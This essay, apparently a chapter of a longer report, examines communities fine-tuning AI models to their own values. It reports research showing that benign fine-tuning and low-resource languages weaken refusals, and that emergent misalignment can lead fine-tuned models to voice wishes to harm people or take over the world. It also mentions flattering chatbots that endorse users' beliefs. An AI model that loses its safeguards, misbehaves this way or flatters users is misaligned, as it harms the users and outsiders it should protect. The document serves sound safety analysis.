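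Kukathas allows the state to step in when a member asks for help. For example, he says that when an immigrant family forces a daughter to marry, a court should annul the marriage if she appeals to it. Okin replies that families have many ways to prevent such an appeal. The school's tutor could give them another way. If it tells a girl's father that she asked about universities in the city, she will probably stop asking, and she may never learn that anyone would help her.

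Kukathas's idea is more useful for AI systems than for whole communities, though, because a school can let pupils stop using the assistant without leaving the group. It could let them do their homework without the AI tutor, keep their questions private, and provide a general chatbot in the library. A clinic could let any patient speak to a nurse instead. These measures are fairly cheap, but a general chatbot is little help to a pupil whose language it handles badly. A small language community's own assistant may be the only one that works, so its makers have to be more careful about what they impose.

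### Whether the assistant should exist at all

All these arguments assume that the school should have an AI tutor at all. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026) mocks this kind of assumption. It is a satirical research paper from a company whose software selects people, mainly the elderly, to be minced into food. After critics complain that the software imposes a single set of values, the company adapts it to 32 communities and proudly reports that it now kills members of each community at close to the rate that community prefers.

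Several details parody real practice. The company throws out complaints from its survey and replaces them with answers a model wrote in the role of various kinds of people. One satisfied customer says, "At least we get a say in how the AI decides to kill." Anyone may opt out by paying a monthly fee, and a person the software selects has ten seconds to appeal.

The serious argument is that an AI system can fit a community's values perfectly and still be one that nobody should build, and that a good fit can even make it more harmful. If the elders on a school council want to keep girls at home, an AI tutor that follows their wishes accurately will do more harm than one that follows them poorly. Hong and colleagues also object to what they call a forced choice, in which developers ask people how an AI system should behave but never whether they want one. A vote on a chatbot's rules can have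 this fault, because somebody has already decided that there will be a chatbot.

The best reply is that fit can still be worthwhile even though, as the satire shows, it isn't enough. Hong and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't regard all alignment work as evil. Their imaginary software has an indefensible purpose, and the people it kills never agreed to it. Te Hiku's speech recogniser had a good purpose before anyone adapted it, since people wanted to search and hear their elders' recordings. Training it to spell northern speech correctly made it better at that. The Hula speakers who built Vavanagi decided for themselves that they wanted a translation tool.

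A developer might also argue that AI is coming anyway, so a community is better off with a version that reflects its own values. The company in the satire makes the same excuse. The argument has some weight for general chatbots, because pupils will use them on their phones whatever a school decides, and without an alternative they would be left with the large companies' defaults. It is a poor argument for making a tutor compulsory, because a school can decline to do that. The organisers at the Kituwah Celebration asked people whether they wanted AI in Cherokee teaching at all, and a school council should ask its pupils the same question before it writes rules for a tutor.

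## What adapting a model does to its safeguards

Suppose the pupils do want an AI tutor, and the school fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own lessons. The lessons contain nothing about weapons, drugs or self-harm, so the school expects the tutor to keep refusing dangerous requests as the original model did. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes almost the same case, a chatbot for high school students. It warns that the people who adapt the model may trust the original safeguards too much, because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken them without anyone noticing.

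Eric Hartford wanted models without refusals, but a community may remove some refusals by accident when it adapts a model only to teach in its own language or to give answers that fit its faith.

### Two kinds of error

To test a model's safeguards, researchers send it a list of harmful requests and count how many it answers. A second model usually does the counting. The result measures how often the model complies rather than how capable it is, since a very small model may answer a request for bomb-making instructions but get the chemistry wrong.

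Researchers count the harmless requests a model refuses as well as the harmful ones it answers, because a model that refused everything would never give a harmful answer. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) subtract the refusal rate for harmless requests from the rate for harmful ones. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones scores 80, while one that refuses everything scores 0.

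A test in English can miss both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals. A model may refuse a harmful request in English but comply with the same request in Portuguese. It may also refuse harmless questions that no English test contains, such as those health workers ask ASHABot about the Lado scheme.

Translating an English test solves only part of the problem, because some harms are specific to a place. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026), a thesis, gives the example of a question that assumes that Bengalis exploit the poor. A general test may include no similar question. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly criticizes the standard safety tests for mainly covering general harms and not cultural taboos.

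### Harmless training, before and after

In 2023 Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 7B on public collections of ordinary questions and answers. They sent each model 330 requests that the companies' usage policies prohibited, and GPT-4 scored the answers for harm from 1 to 5. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a collection of about 52,000 examples, the share of requests that received answers with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2.

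Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations for the damage. The model may lose its refusals as it learns something else, or training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to avoid harm. Both could apply to a community's data, which probably consists almost entirely of questions with helpful answers. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning also succeeded more often than others, so an average across topics can hide a serious weakness in one of them.

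Those models are now obsolete. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer open-weight models and tested whether the language of the training data matters. They had a model write 1,000 questions and answers in English, checked that none concerned anything dangerous, and translated the set into eight other languages. They fine-tuned six small models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) on each version. Then they sent the models 440 harmful requests, both in English and in the language of the training data. Native speakers had corrected the translated requests.

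The table gives the share of harmful requests that the three smallest models answered, before and after training.

| Model | Training language | Test in English | Test in the training language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
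| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

Fine-tuning itself, more than the language, badly weakened Gemma's safeguards. Training on the English version of the same data raised its rate in English to 65.5%.

A community also shouldn't test only in its own language. The Hindi version of Llama seemed to have become safer in Hindi, but in English it answered 16 percentage points more of the harmful requests, and many Hindi speakers use both languages. Qwen answered fewer harmful requests after training, but it also answered fewer harmless ones, so the drop isn't a good sign. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that the training damaged the model generally.

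The models with 3 or 4 billion parameters changed less, but testing them in English could be very misleading. After training in other languages, Gemma 3 4B generally answered fewer harmful requests in English, but the version trained in Portuguese answered four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as the original had. Scores on a general knowledge test didn't reliably predict any of these changes, so a school can't infer from an AI tutor's improved lessons that it still refuses harmful requests.

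Small models are the ones a community can most easily afford to train, so the results matter even though they may not hold for the largest models. A smaller check on models with 8 and 14 billion parameters found the same mixed pattern, with Llama answering more harmful requests in English and Qwen fewer. A more important limit is that Hawkins and colleagues translated one set of English material, so they tested a change of language but not of culture. A community's own writing might do more damage to the safeguards, or less.

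### Training a model on values

In *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained 154 copies of Llama 2 7B to match different sets of values, such as security, tradition, pleasure and power. The training material was about 8,000 arguments on social issues, hardly any of them toxic. The researchers then gave the models the beginnings of toxic sentences to complete. The measured probability of toxic text was 17% for the original model and averaged 31% for the trained copies.

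The training content probably mattered, because training the same model on ordinary instructions reduced the figure to about 5%. The effect also differed by value. Models that put pleasure first produced more sexual content and more answers that encouraged physical harm. Those that put power first produced more hate speech but less material that helped with physical violence.

This is weaker evidence about communities than it looks, because most parishes and farming associations have more balanced priorities than the value profiles in the experiment. Fourteen of the profiles were artificial extremes, such as a person who cares only about pleasure. The other 140 came from real people in the European Social Survey, but the researchers picked those who most resembled the extremes. The original model also seems to have been the version that Meta hadn't trained to refuse harmful requests, so the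 experiment shows that values can affect what a model writes, but not that they weaken its refusals.

Training on values can also strengthen a model's safeguards. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026), Arora, Schluter and colleagues trained eight open-weight models on 15 values, one at a time, by rewarding answers that expressed the value. Training for empathy, honesty, legality or privacy made the models refuse more of a set of 500 harmful instructions. Training for creativity reduced refusals, and did so more than training for violence or deception.

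Creativity and violence can't be compared fairly, because creativity had over 30,000 training examples and violence had only 637, and the models trained on those 637 rarely expressed violence. Some of the improvement from the gentler values may also come from the training examples, since other researchers had originally collected some of them to teach safety. Still, the results suggest that a storytelling service such as NovelAI should watch its safeguards more closely than a congregation that wants a kind and law-abiding assistant. The congregation should watch for a different effect. Training on any of the values made the models more inclined to validate whatever the user said, which is a problem in an assistant that advises people in distress.

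Better training can't make some values safe, because following them faithfully is itself harmful. Gab's Hitler chatbot, for example, couldn't portray Hitler accurately and also be harmless. *When Personas Become Harmful* (2026) describes training Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models that play characters with harmful views. Training towards "global citizenship" values made the answers less harmful while keeping them fairly true to the character, but ignoring the character altogether was safer still.

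### Emergent misalignment

A model with weakened safeguards helps users who ask for something harmful. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful answers to innocent questions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on code that contained security flaws. When they then asked the model about unrelated subjects, its answers sometimes expressed a wish to hurt people or take over the world, although the training data contained nothing of the kind. They called this emergent misalignment.

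Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the first results relied heavily on eight questions, which Betley's team had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. The model gave misaligned answers to those questions 20% of the time, compared with 6% for 48 questions the team had fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein wrote a larger test of 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A DeepSeek model trained on sound code replied that it would end the friendship. The same model trained on flawed code described hunting the person down with a gun. Because any fine-tuning can change a model somewhat, only the difference between the two can be attributed to the flawed code.

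They confirmed the effect in GPT-4o. Of 12 open-weight models, only two became misaligned in both of two training runs, and three others did in one. The two that did in both had more than 200 billion parameters each. This is limited reassurance for communities, which mostly train much smaller models, because *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) cites other research that found the effect in models of many sizes, and says that its cause is still disputed.

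Different training data may explain part of the disagreement. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model showed no emergent misalignment after training on flawed code, but showed it at a rate of about 42% after training on medical data.

None of these experiments used a community's values as the training data. Prayers and farming advice don't much resemble code with hidden security flaws, so there is little reason to expect the same result from training on them. A health association has more reason to worry, because it might train a model on years of old advice without removing the dangerous parts. So does a political group that trains a model on material that presents cruelty as admirable.

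Teams can often avoid this misalignment. In the coding experiments, the models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs where open-weight models became misaligned, an earlier saved copy had at least 90% of the skill and no significant misalignment. To find such a copy, a team has to save copies during training and test each one on subjects unrelated to the task.

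### Languages in which safeguards were already weak

Leaving a model's parameters unchanged doesn't guarantee that it will be safe in a community's language. Aziz and colleagues tested three open-weight models from 2024 in 23 languages, without adapting them. In ten languages that are common on the web, such as English, Polish and Japanese, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests on average. In Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba, they refused 43.9%. They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in those six languages, so they hadn't simply stopped working there.

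The models behind these averages varied a lot. In the six languages, Google's Gemma 2 9B still refused 70.3% of harmful requests, while Qwen2.5 7B refused 28.8%. Newer models may do better in all six, but a community choosing a base model should test the candidates in its own language, because models that look equally safe in English can differ widely in Sinhala.

A model may fail to refuse a harmful request because it doesn't detect the harm, or it may detect the harm and answer anyway. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful and harmless requests in the less common languages still produced different activity inside the models, but the signal was often too weak to trigger a refusal. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports a similar result for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. In most combinations of language and model, harmful requests kept less than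 10% of the refusal signal they had in English. The signal weakened even though the models represented literal translations and locally worded versions of a request in much the same way.

In these languages, local work may be the best way to make a model safer. The thesis on cultural harm describes training Mistral 7B on pairs of answers that reflected people's judgements about their own cultures. The share of harmful answers on its cultural test fell from 71.96% to 3.07%. The same project built both the training data and the test, so the model may have learned that test's standard of offence better than anyone else's. Even so, general safety training had left a lot of room for improvement.

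Knowing about a culture doesn't by itself stop a model from insulting it. *AdaCultureSafe* (2026) found that the two abilities were largely separate, and suggests teaching models cultural facts in one stage of training and general safety rules in another. Making the model base its answers on what it knew about a culture raised its safety score from roughly 56 to 68, which is a useful gain, though the model evidently still made many mistakes.

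### Remedies and their costs

The cheapest remedy is to add examples of refusals to the training data. Qi and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Alpaca:

| Refusal examples added | Requests with the most harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Before any fine-tuning | 5.5% |
| None | 31.8% |
| 250 | 21.8% |
| 500 | 19.7% |
| 1,000 | 22.1% |

The first few hundred examples helped, but adding more didn't fully return the model to its original state. A community would also have to write the examples in its own language or have someone check a translation.

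The wording of the training examples also affects safety. *Beyond Creed* (2026) compared refusals written as expressions of a religious creed with refusals that gave nearly the same reasons without any religious identity, and the second kind made the model safer. A religious group can still have its assistant speak from within the faith, but it should probably write the training examples about weapons or self-harm as plain, direct refusals.

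Training a model more gently can help preserve its safeguards, but a team that tests only in English can overestimate how much. When Hawkins and colleagues trained Gemma 3 1B on Hindi with gentler settings, its rate of harmful answers in English rose to 44.8%, compared with 76.8% under stronger settings. In Hindi, the rate rose to 43.3%, slightly higher than under the stronger settings.

A team could also remove the examples that weaken safeguards before training. *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026) proposes a way to find them in data from several languages. This is harder than searching for dangerous words, because innocent-looking examples can also weaken safeguards. For a community with only a few thousand sentences, discarding any of them is also a loss.

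Changing the prompt instead of the model avoids much of the risk. Choi and colleagues also tried describing the desired values in a prompt, without any training. The probability of toxic text was 17.7%, almost the same as for the original model. But the prompted model followed the values less closely, and it made negative statements about groups of people about twice as often as it did without the prompt. Communities whose standards fit in a prompt have a good reason to try one first, but the result still needs testing.

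A community can keep adjusting its model's values without changing the safety check if a separate filter reads each request or answer and blocks the dangerous ones. Ready-made filters don't suit every community's messages, as the PROMPTS team found. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that translating a message into English and checking the translation worked better than multilingual filters for most of the less common languages. It also warns that translation can lose the intent of a harmful request. Reading the original message as well, as ASHABot's model does, may reduce such errors.

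*BYOL* (2026), a project for adding languages to existing models, combined adapted models with the originals. This helped preserve the originals' behaviour on English tests of bias and toxicity, but the developers doubt that it is enough to keep a model safe in other languages. They recommend a filter for each language or small family of languages. One such filter is SEALGuard, for the languages of Southeast Asia. Most small communities don't have the data to build a whole filter.

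Aziz and colleagues propose a method that takes less work. They train a small classifier on the model's internal activity, using data from common languages, and then need only 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the new language. The classifier makes the model more likely to refuse requests it classifies as harmful and less likely to refuse those it classifies as harmless. Across the six less common languages, the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from about 34 points to 54.5. A few native speakers could write 64 examples in an afternoon. But the method requires access to the model's internals, so a community that rents a closed model can't use it.

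Whoever runs a filter decides what it blocks. If a health association uses a company's filter, the filter may reject ordinary questions about contraception. It also protects only people who use the association's service. If the association publishes its model, anyone who downloads it can run it without the filter.

Removing dangerous material from the text a model first learns from could keep a safeguard in place even if later training weakens the model's refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that this filtering can give open-weight models safeguards that resist tampering, because a model can't reveal what it never learned. A community could then change the model's manners, language and politics without teaching it the dangerous material.

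Only the developer of the base model can do this, and only before training begins. Qi and colleagues noted in 2023 that the approach takes a lot of resources and can't prevent every harmful answer, because a model may work some things out from what remains. The developer also has to decide how much biology to remove from a model that may later answer questions about infections. A community can put dangerous material back through the documents it adds for retrieval. Removing knowledge does little to prevent fraud, bullying or encouragement to self-harm, which require no rare expertise. The school would still have to check how its tutor answers a pupil who says, in the words pupils there would use, that she wants to die.

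## Whether many sets of values are safer than one

A careful school can test its AI tutor, find requests it should refuse but doesn't, and fix those failures. But thousands of other groups may also adapt models, and some won't test them. Variety could therefore make AI safer for the people each model suits but more dangerous for everyone else.

The first argument for variety is that if every clinic, bank and school relies on one model, a fault in it reaches all of them at once, and nobody has a different model to check it against. A single default set of values also lets the company that writes it decide for hundreds of millions of people what counts as polite, fair or too dangerous to discuss. And people have more reason to trust an assistant that their own institutions back, as mothers do with PROMPTS, which uses the county government's name.

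The first argument against variety is that people who want to do harm need only one model with weak safeguards, so everyone's risk depends on the least careful builder. Separate models may also deepen division if each group learns about disputes from a model built around its own views. And a government that wants common rules could bring half a dozen companies together to discuss them, but not ten thousand parishes, parties and hobby groups.

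### Ten institutions and one model

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" to describe many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if everyone plants the same crop.

Suppose ten banks each wrongly reject 5% of the people who deserve a loan. If all ten use the same model, they reject the same people, so 5,000 of every 100,000 deserving applicants can't borrow anywhere. If the banks use ten models whose errors are independent, the chance that all ten wrongly reject a particular person is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in 10 trillion. The banks still make as many mistakes on average, but the mistakes are spread across more people, so practically everyone who deserves a loan can get one somewhere.

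Kleinberg and Raghavan found that a monoculture can do damage even when the shared algorithm is good. A firm may hire better staff by switching to an algorithm that is more accurate than its own judgement. But if every firm switches to the same algorithm, their hires can be worse overall, because the firms no longer have several independent opinions of each candidate.

Raghavan and the philosopher Brian Hedden have since argued that critics exaggerate the danger. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) points out that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one however many algorithms the employers use. A shared algorithm changes who those ten are. A badly biased one might exclude a whole ethnic group, but separate algorithms can also leave out a group by chance, and bias is easier to find and fix when there is only one algorithm to inspect.

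Hedden and Raghavan also reply that one model can contain many opinions. In a simulation with 1,000 candidates, they compared firms that shared one noisy estimate of each candidate, firms that each had their own, and firms that shared the average of the separate estimates. The shared average led to the best hiring, the separate estimates did almost as well, and the single estimate did worst. They admit that nobody may want to pay to collect separate estimates just to average them.

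The argument about fixed places applies to jobs and probably to loans, since lenders have a limited amount to lend, but not to most of what community assistants do. If an assistant tells one mother the wrong dose, no other mother gets a right answer as a result. A shared fault is worse here than in hiring, because a mother who checks a doubtful answer with a second app may get the same mistake and take it as confirmation.

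Hedden and Raghavan think the best argument for variety is that separate groups explore more. Suppose two treatments are available and the better one happens to fail in its first few patients. If all doctors share their results and always choose what looks best, they may abandon it for good. Doctors in separate groups see different early results, so some of them will probably keep using it. Hedden and Raghavan prove, for a simple model of such choices, that over a long enough period separate groups are more likely to produce the evidence that identifies the better option.

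Communities that try different rules for their assistants could produce useful evidence in the same way. With a single default, nobody could learn whether people on parole do better when a chatbot sends them to a lawyer first. But somebody has to gather the evidence, and the communities in the earlier cases published little about how well their assistants worked.

### Why models built on the same base share mistakes

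The figure of one in 10 trillion depends on models making independent errors, and real models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that pairs of models gave to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time expected by chance. In another set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

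Models from the same company shared more of their mistakes, as did models with the same base architecture. This is unsurprising because a model built from another keeps most of what the first one learned, including its errors. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. If that continues, the best models will become less and less useful for checking each other's answers.

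Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate résumés for a simulated job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms shared one model, 75% of applicants would get no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms chose independently at random. When the firms used various models, about 20% got none. That is much too high for 20 independent opinions, though it isn't an error rate, because some of those applicants may have been plainly unsuitable.

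How people adapt a shared base model also affects how often the resulting systems fail the same people. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measured how often several systems all failed the same person, then divided this by the rate expected if the failures were independent. If two systems each fail 5% of people independently, both are expected to fail 0.25% of people. If they fail the same 5%, the measure is 20. Systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. Systems adapted from the same base model gave mixed results. Training only a small new layer on top of the base led to more shared failures than fine-tuning the whole model did.

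Fine-tuning may make the mistakes of a community's model less like those of other models, but it weakens the safeguards more than a prompt does. A prompt presumably leaves more of the base model's mistakes in place.

The research on monoculture therefore supports using a variety of base models more clearly than having a variety of values. ASHABot and Shiksha Copilot follow different rules for different people, but both used GPT-4, so a factual error in GPT-4 could affect both a village clinic and a classroom. Conversely, two companies with identical values could train on different data and make different mistakes. A community that wants protection from shared errors should check its assistant's answers against a model from another developer, and shouldn't assume that its own constitution makes the assistant independent.

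### When one failure is enough

Having ten banks helps an honest applicant, who needs only one of them to get the decision right. Having ten models makes misuse easier, because a person who wants help with a poison can try each one until one wrongly answers. That person could succeed even if each model wrongly answered only 5% of dangerous requests.

| | One shared model | Ten independent models |
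|---|---|---|
| All ten banks wrongly reject a deserving applicant | 5% | About 1 in 10 trillion |
| At least one model answers a dangerous request | 5% | 40% |

Real builders also differ in how careful they are, which makes the problem worse. If 99 models each answer 1% of dangerous requests and one model answers 90%, the average is below 2%. But anyone who finds the careless model has a 90% chance of getting an answer.

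The table exaggerates the benefit of a single model, because a determined person can reword a request until the model answers. It also leaves out how capable the models are. A parish's small chatbot barely increases the risk of a chemical attack if it is less useful for chemistry than a model anyone can already download. For that kind of harm, the risk depends mainly on the most capable model with weak safeguards, which few communities will build.

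Each additional careless model puts its own users at risk. A lonely teenager who talks to her youth group's assistant uses it because her friends do, not because she looked for the least careful model online. If it encourages her to starve herself, the safer models elsewhere don't help her. A small community project seems more likely to hurt someone this way than to cause a catastrophe, which is what people worried about variety tend to concentrate on.

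One widely used model is easier to fix than many separate ones. Its owner can correct a dangerous answer for every user in a day, whereas a hundred groups with their own copies must each hear about the fault, understand it and fix it, and many won't have anyone whose job that is. But if the owner of the shared model makes a bad change, it reaches every user just as quickly.

### How alike the models' answers are

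*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Meta, tested whether the many models companies sell already give users plenty of values to choose from. The researchers recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and compared their preferences with the answers of 21 leading models.

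Each person saw 20 everyday requests from a set of 60 and picked the best of four answers to each. Most requests had answers written to differ on one of two scales that researchers use to compare values around the world. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to individual self-expression. For example, a traditional answer to someone struggling with a loss may be that their faith can support them, while a secular one may be that healing takes time.

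People varied widely within every country, but the models hardly varied in English, where nearly all their answers favoured secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the range the models covered. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and some gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

The method probably explains part of this gap. Only about 14 of each person's 20 requests concerned these two scales, while the researchers averaged each model's score over all the relevant requests and tested it 20 times, so people's scores vary more by chance. People also chose among answers that researchers had deliberately made different, whereas the models wrote their own answers. Still, chance doesn't explain why nearly all the models ended up in the same corner.

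The sameness also makes it harder for companies to learn what people want. People who rate answers for preference training can't choose a religious answer if the model didn't offer one. In sets of four answers, the models included a traditional one only 15% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values", the share rose to 60%. Answers from one model with this instruction were more useful for learning people's values than answers from 21 models without it. They then used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons.

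The models had evidently learned about traditional values, but their default answers didn't reflect them. This weakens one argument for separate models, since a company could offer much more variety by changing the instructions it gives a single model. It doesn't weaken the argument about power, because the company would still choose which values to offer.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) reported that models also resemble one another in open-ended writing. They gave more than 70 models 100 requests that had no single right answer, and used software to measure how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models said that time is a river. Two models from the same family wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

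These numbers are less alarming than they sound. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that the original study compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher than that. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even answers expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. So the lower end of Jiang and colleagues' range is about what we would expect from two different ideas.

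Some of the effect remained after this check, as the original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. But no one knows whether people would do better, since "time is a river" is an ancient human metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people for comparison, but left them out because they suspected AI had written most of them.

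The study of values matters more for safety than the study of metaphors. It is a bit dull if every chatbot compares time to a river, but if every chatbot gives a grieving believer a secular answer, many people are badly served and have a reason to look for a chatbot from a company like Gab.

### Variety inside a single system

If variety has benefits but separate builders bring risks, a single model might serve many values instead. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, describes three ways to do this. Suppose a man asks whether he should move his elderly mother into a care home.

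Under Overton pluralism, named after the range of opinions a society finds acceptable, the model gives him all the reasonable answers. It might say that a son owes his mother care at home, that the choice is hers, and that trained nurses may look after her better. Under steerable pluralism, the model answers faithfully from a particular perspective, such as a devout Confucian's, when asked. Under distributional pluralism, its answers match those of a population. If 70% of people in his country would keep her at home, it gives that answer 70% of the time. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) treats these as separate goals, and a model could achieve one without the others.

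Distributional pluralism is more useful to a researcher who wants to predict survey results than to this man, whose advice would be chosen at random. Overton pluralism suits a general assistant, but somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable. Most of the communities in this account want steerable pluralism because it would give them an assistant that reliably answers from their own point of view.

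It can be hard for a community to tell whether a model has adopted its values. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of organisations with different policies, argues that a model should adopt a policy instead of imitating its results. In one of the areas it tested, models gave similarly accurate answers even though they differed widely in how closely they followed the intended process. A model that reaches the right answer for the wrong reason may fail on unusual cases, so a community should test difficult cases as well as common ones.

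Modular pluralism lets communities take part in an AI system without each having to build a whole assistant. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) describes a large general model that works with a group of much smaller models, of about 7 billion parameters each. Each small model is trained on text that represents one community or perspective. When someone asks a question, the small models generate text reflecting those perspectives, and the large model uses it in its answer. To give a range of views, the system also needs a model to summarise all the contributions. A new community can join by adding a small model, without retraining the large one.

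The developers report that this improved pluralism across many large models and sets of test questions. They also say that enough representative text may be hard to collect, and that people who belong to several communities at once are another challenge. A deaf Catholic, for example, may get a Catholic view and a deaf view, but not one that matches her own.

This design addresses some of the worries about variety. The large model writes the final answer, so its owner can maintain the safeguards in one place, and users hear from people unlike themselves. But the owner also decides when to consult a community's model and how much of its advice to keep. A summary can reduce a firm objection to "some people disagree", and the community may never find out. The owner can ignore a community whose model only gives advice, whereas Te Hiku's specialists can stop a release. Variety may not require separate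 models. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes training a single small model to give the range of views by itself, which would be cheaper, but the communities would own no part of the system.

A chatbot could also display the different views separately. In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) propose showing several characters side by side, each with its own perspective, much as Rozado and McIntosh's chatbot gave three political answers. They argue that a single confident voice encourages people to stop thinking, and cite research in which flattering chatbots endorsed users' beliefs almost 50% more than other people did.

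That finding matters for the worry about division because a shared model doesn't give a society shared opinions if its answers agree with each user. The persuasion experiments with slanted chatbots don't show whether partisan assistants divide people more than a flattering general one does. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have rarely tested chatbots with several characters on real users. The characters also usually come from the same underlying model, so they may disagree about politics and still share a factual mistake.

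### Who gets power over the norms

None of these designs addresses objections to the companies' power itself. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, argue that models reproduce the views of powerful institutions because those institutions decide what counts as helpful or harmful. The models then spread those views until they seem normal, which strengthens the institutions. On this account, adding more kinds of people to a training dataset isn't enough, because those people supply opinions but the company still decides. After the Collective Constitutional AI experiment, Anthropic adopted only one of the public's principles in its later models.

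Peter and Devlin want alignment to include context, pluralism and participation. Context means saying who will use a model and for what. A tool that advises voters, for instance, needs different rules from a video game character. Pluralism means leaving room for disagreement instead of averaging it away, and participation means giving people real influence over the result. They don't claim this could replace wider social change.

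Their complaint about the large companies is fair, but moving power to smaller builders doesn't always spread it among the people affected. Longbeard chooses the texts for a Catholic assistant, and Torba chose Arya's position on the Holocaust. A user can leave either assistant more easily than she can avoid a default built into phones and office programs, but this protects her only if she knows what the builder has chosen. That knowledge matters more when she trusts the assistant, since people are less likely to check one that seems to come from their own community.

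Leibo and colleagues offer a more hopeful picture of how different norms can coexist. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) compares society to a patchwork quilt in which each patch has its own norms. The patches don't need to match as long as they are held together by the stitching, which stands for the ways people learn each other's norms, adapt and settle conflicts. Leibo and colleagues answer the charge of relativism by saying that norms may vary, but researchers can rigorously study which of these methods work. The aim is to stop conflicts from escalating until they tear the communities apart.

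This is a sensible way to think about a school or a city, where people with different norms have to deal with one another. It applies less well to separate chatbots, which don't need to deal with one another. If a Catholic assistant and a secular one never meet, no stitching forms between them. Groups can also live in peace with one another while treating their own members unjustly. The elders who wanted a tutor to keep girls at home could get on well with their neighbours.

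In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel argued that AI designers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, and that they don't need to discover the one true morality. People often support the same rule for different reasons. A Catholic may refuse to help a poisoner because life is sacred, and an atheist because the victim wants to live, but both can accept a model that refuses.

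Gabriel's approach lets communities share some rules without sharing all their values, but it doesn't show how many rules they will agree on. Fewer people will endorse a principle as it becomes more detailed, but a very general one may give a model little guidance.

### A floor with variation above it

The usual compromise is to set minimum rules against severe harm for everyone and let each community add its own. AI Dungeon already takes this approach to private stories, where its only limit is on the sexual exploitation of children.

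A worldwide minimum standard should clearly forbid some uses of AI. No community needs an assistant that helps someone make a nerve agent or blackmail a child. The victims are often outsiders who never agreed to the community's rules, and the harm can't be undone. Other matters should clearly be left to each community, including manners, sources of religious authority and most politics. Local law can settle some other questions without a worldwide rule, as India's does on revealing an unborn child's sex.

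The difficult cases are those where communities disagree about what the harm is. For example, a 16-year-old might ask a religious group's assistant about contraception. A nurse may think that refusing to answer puts the girl at risk, while the group thinks that answering does. Assisted dying raises the same problem. In these cases, Gabriel's test mostly shows that there is no agreement to build on, and a minimum standard based on one side's view would impose that side's morality on everyone.

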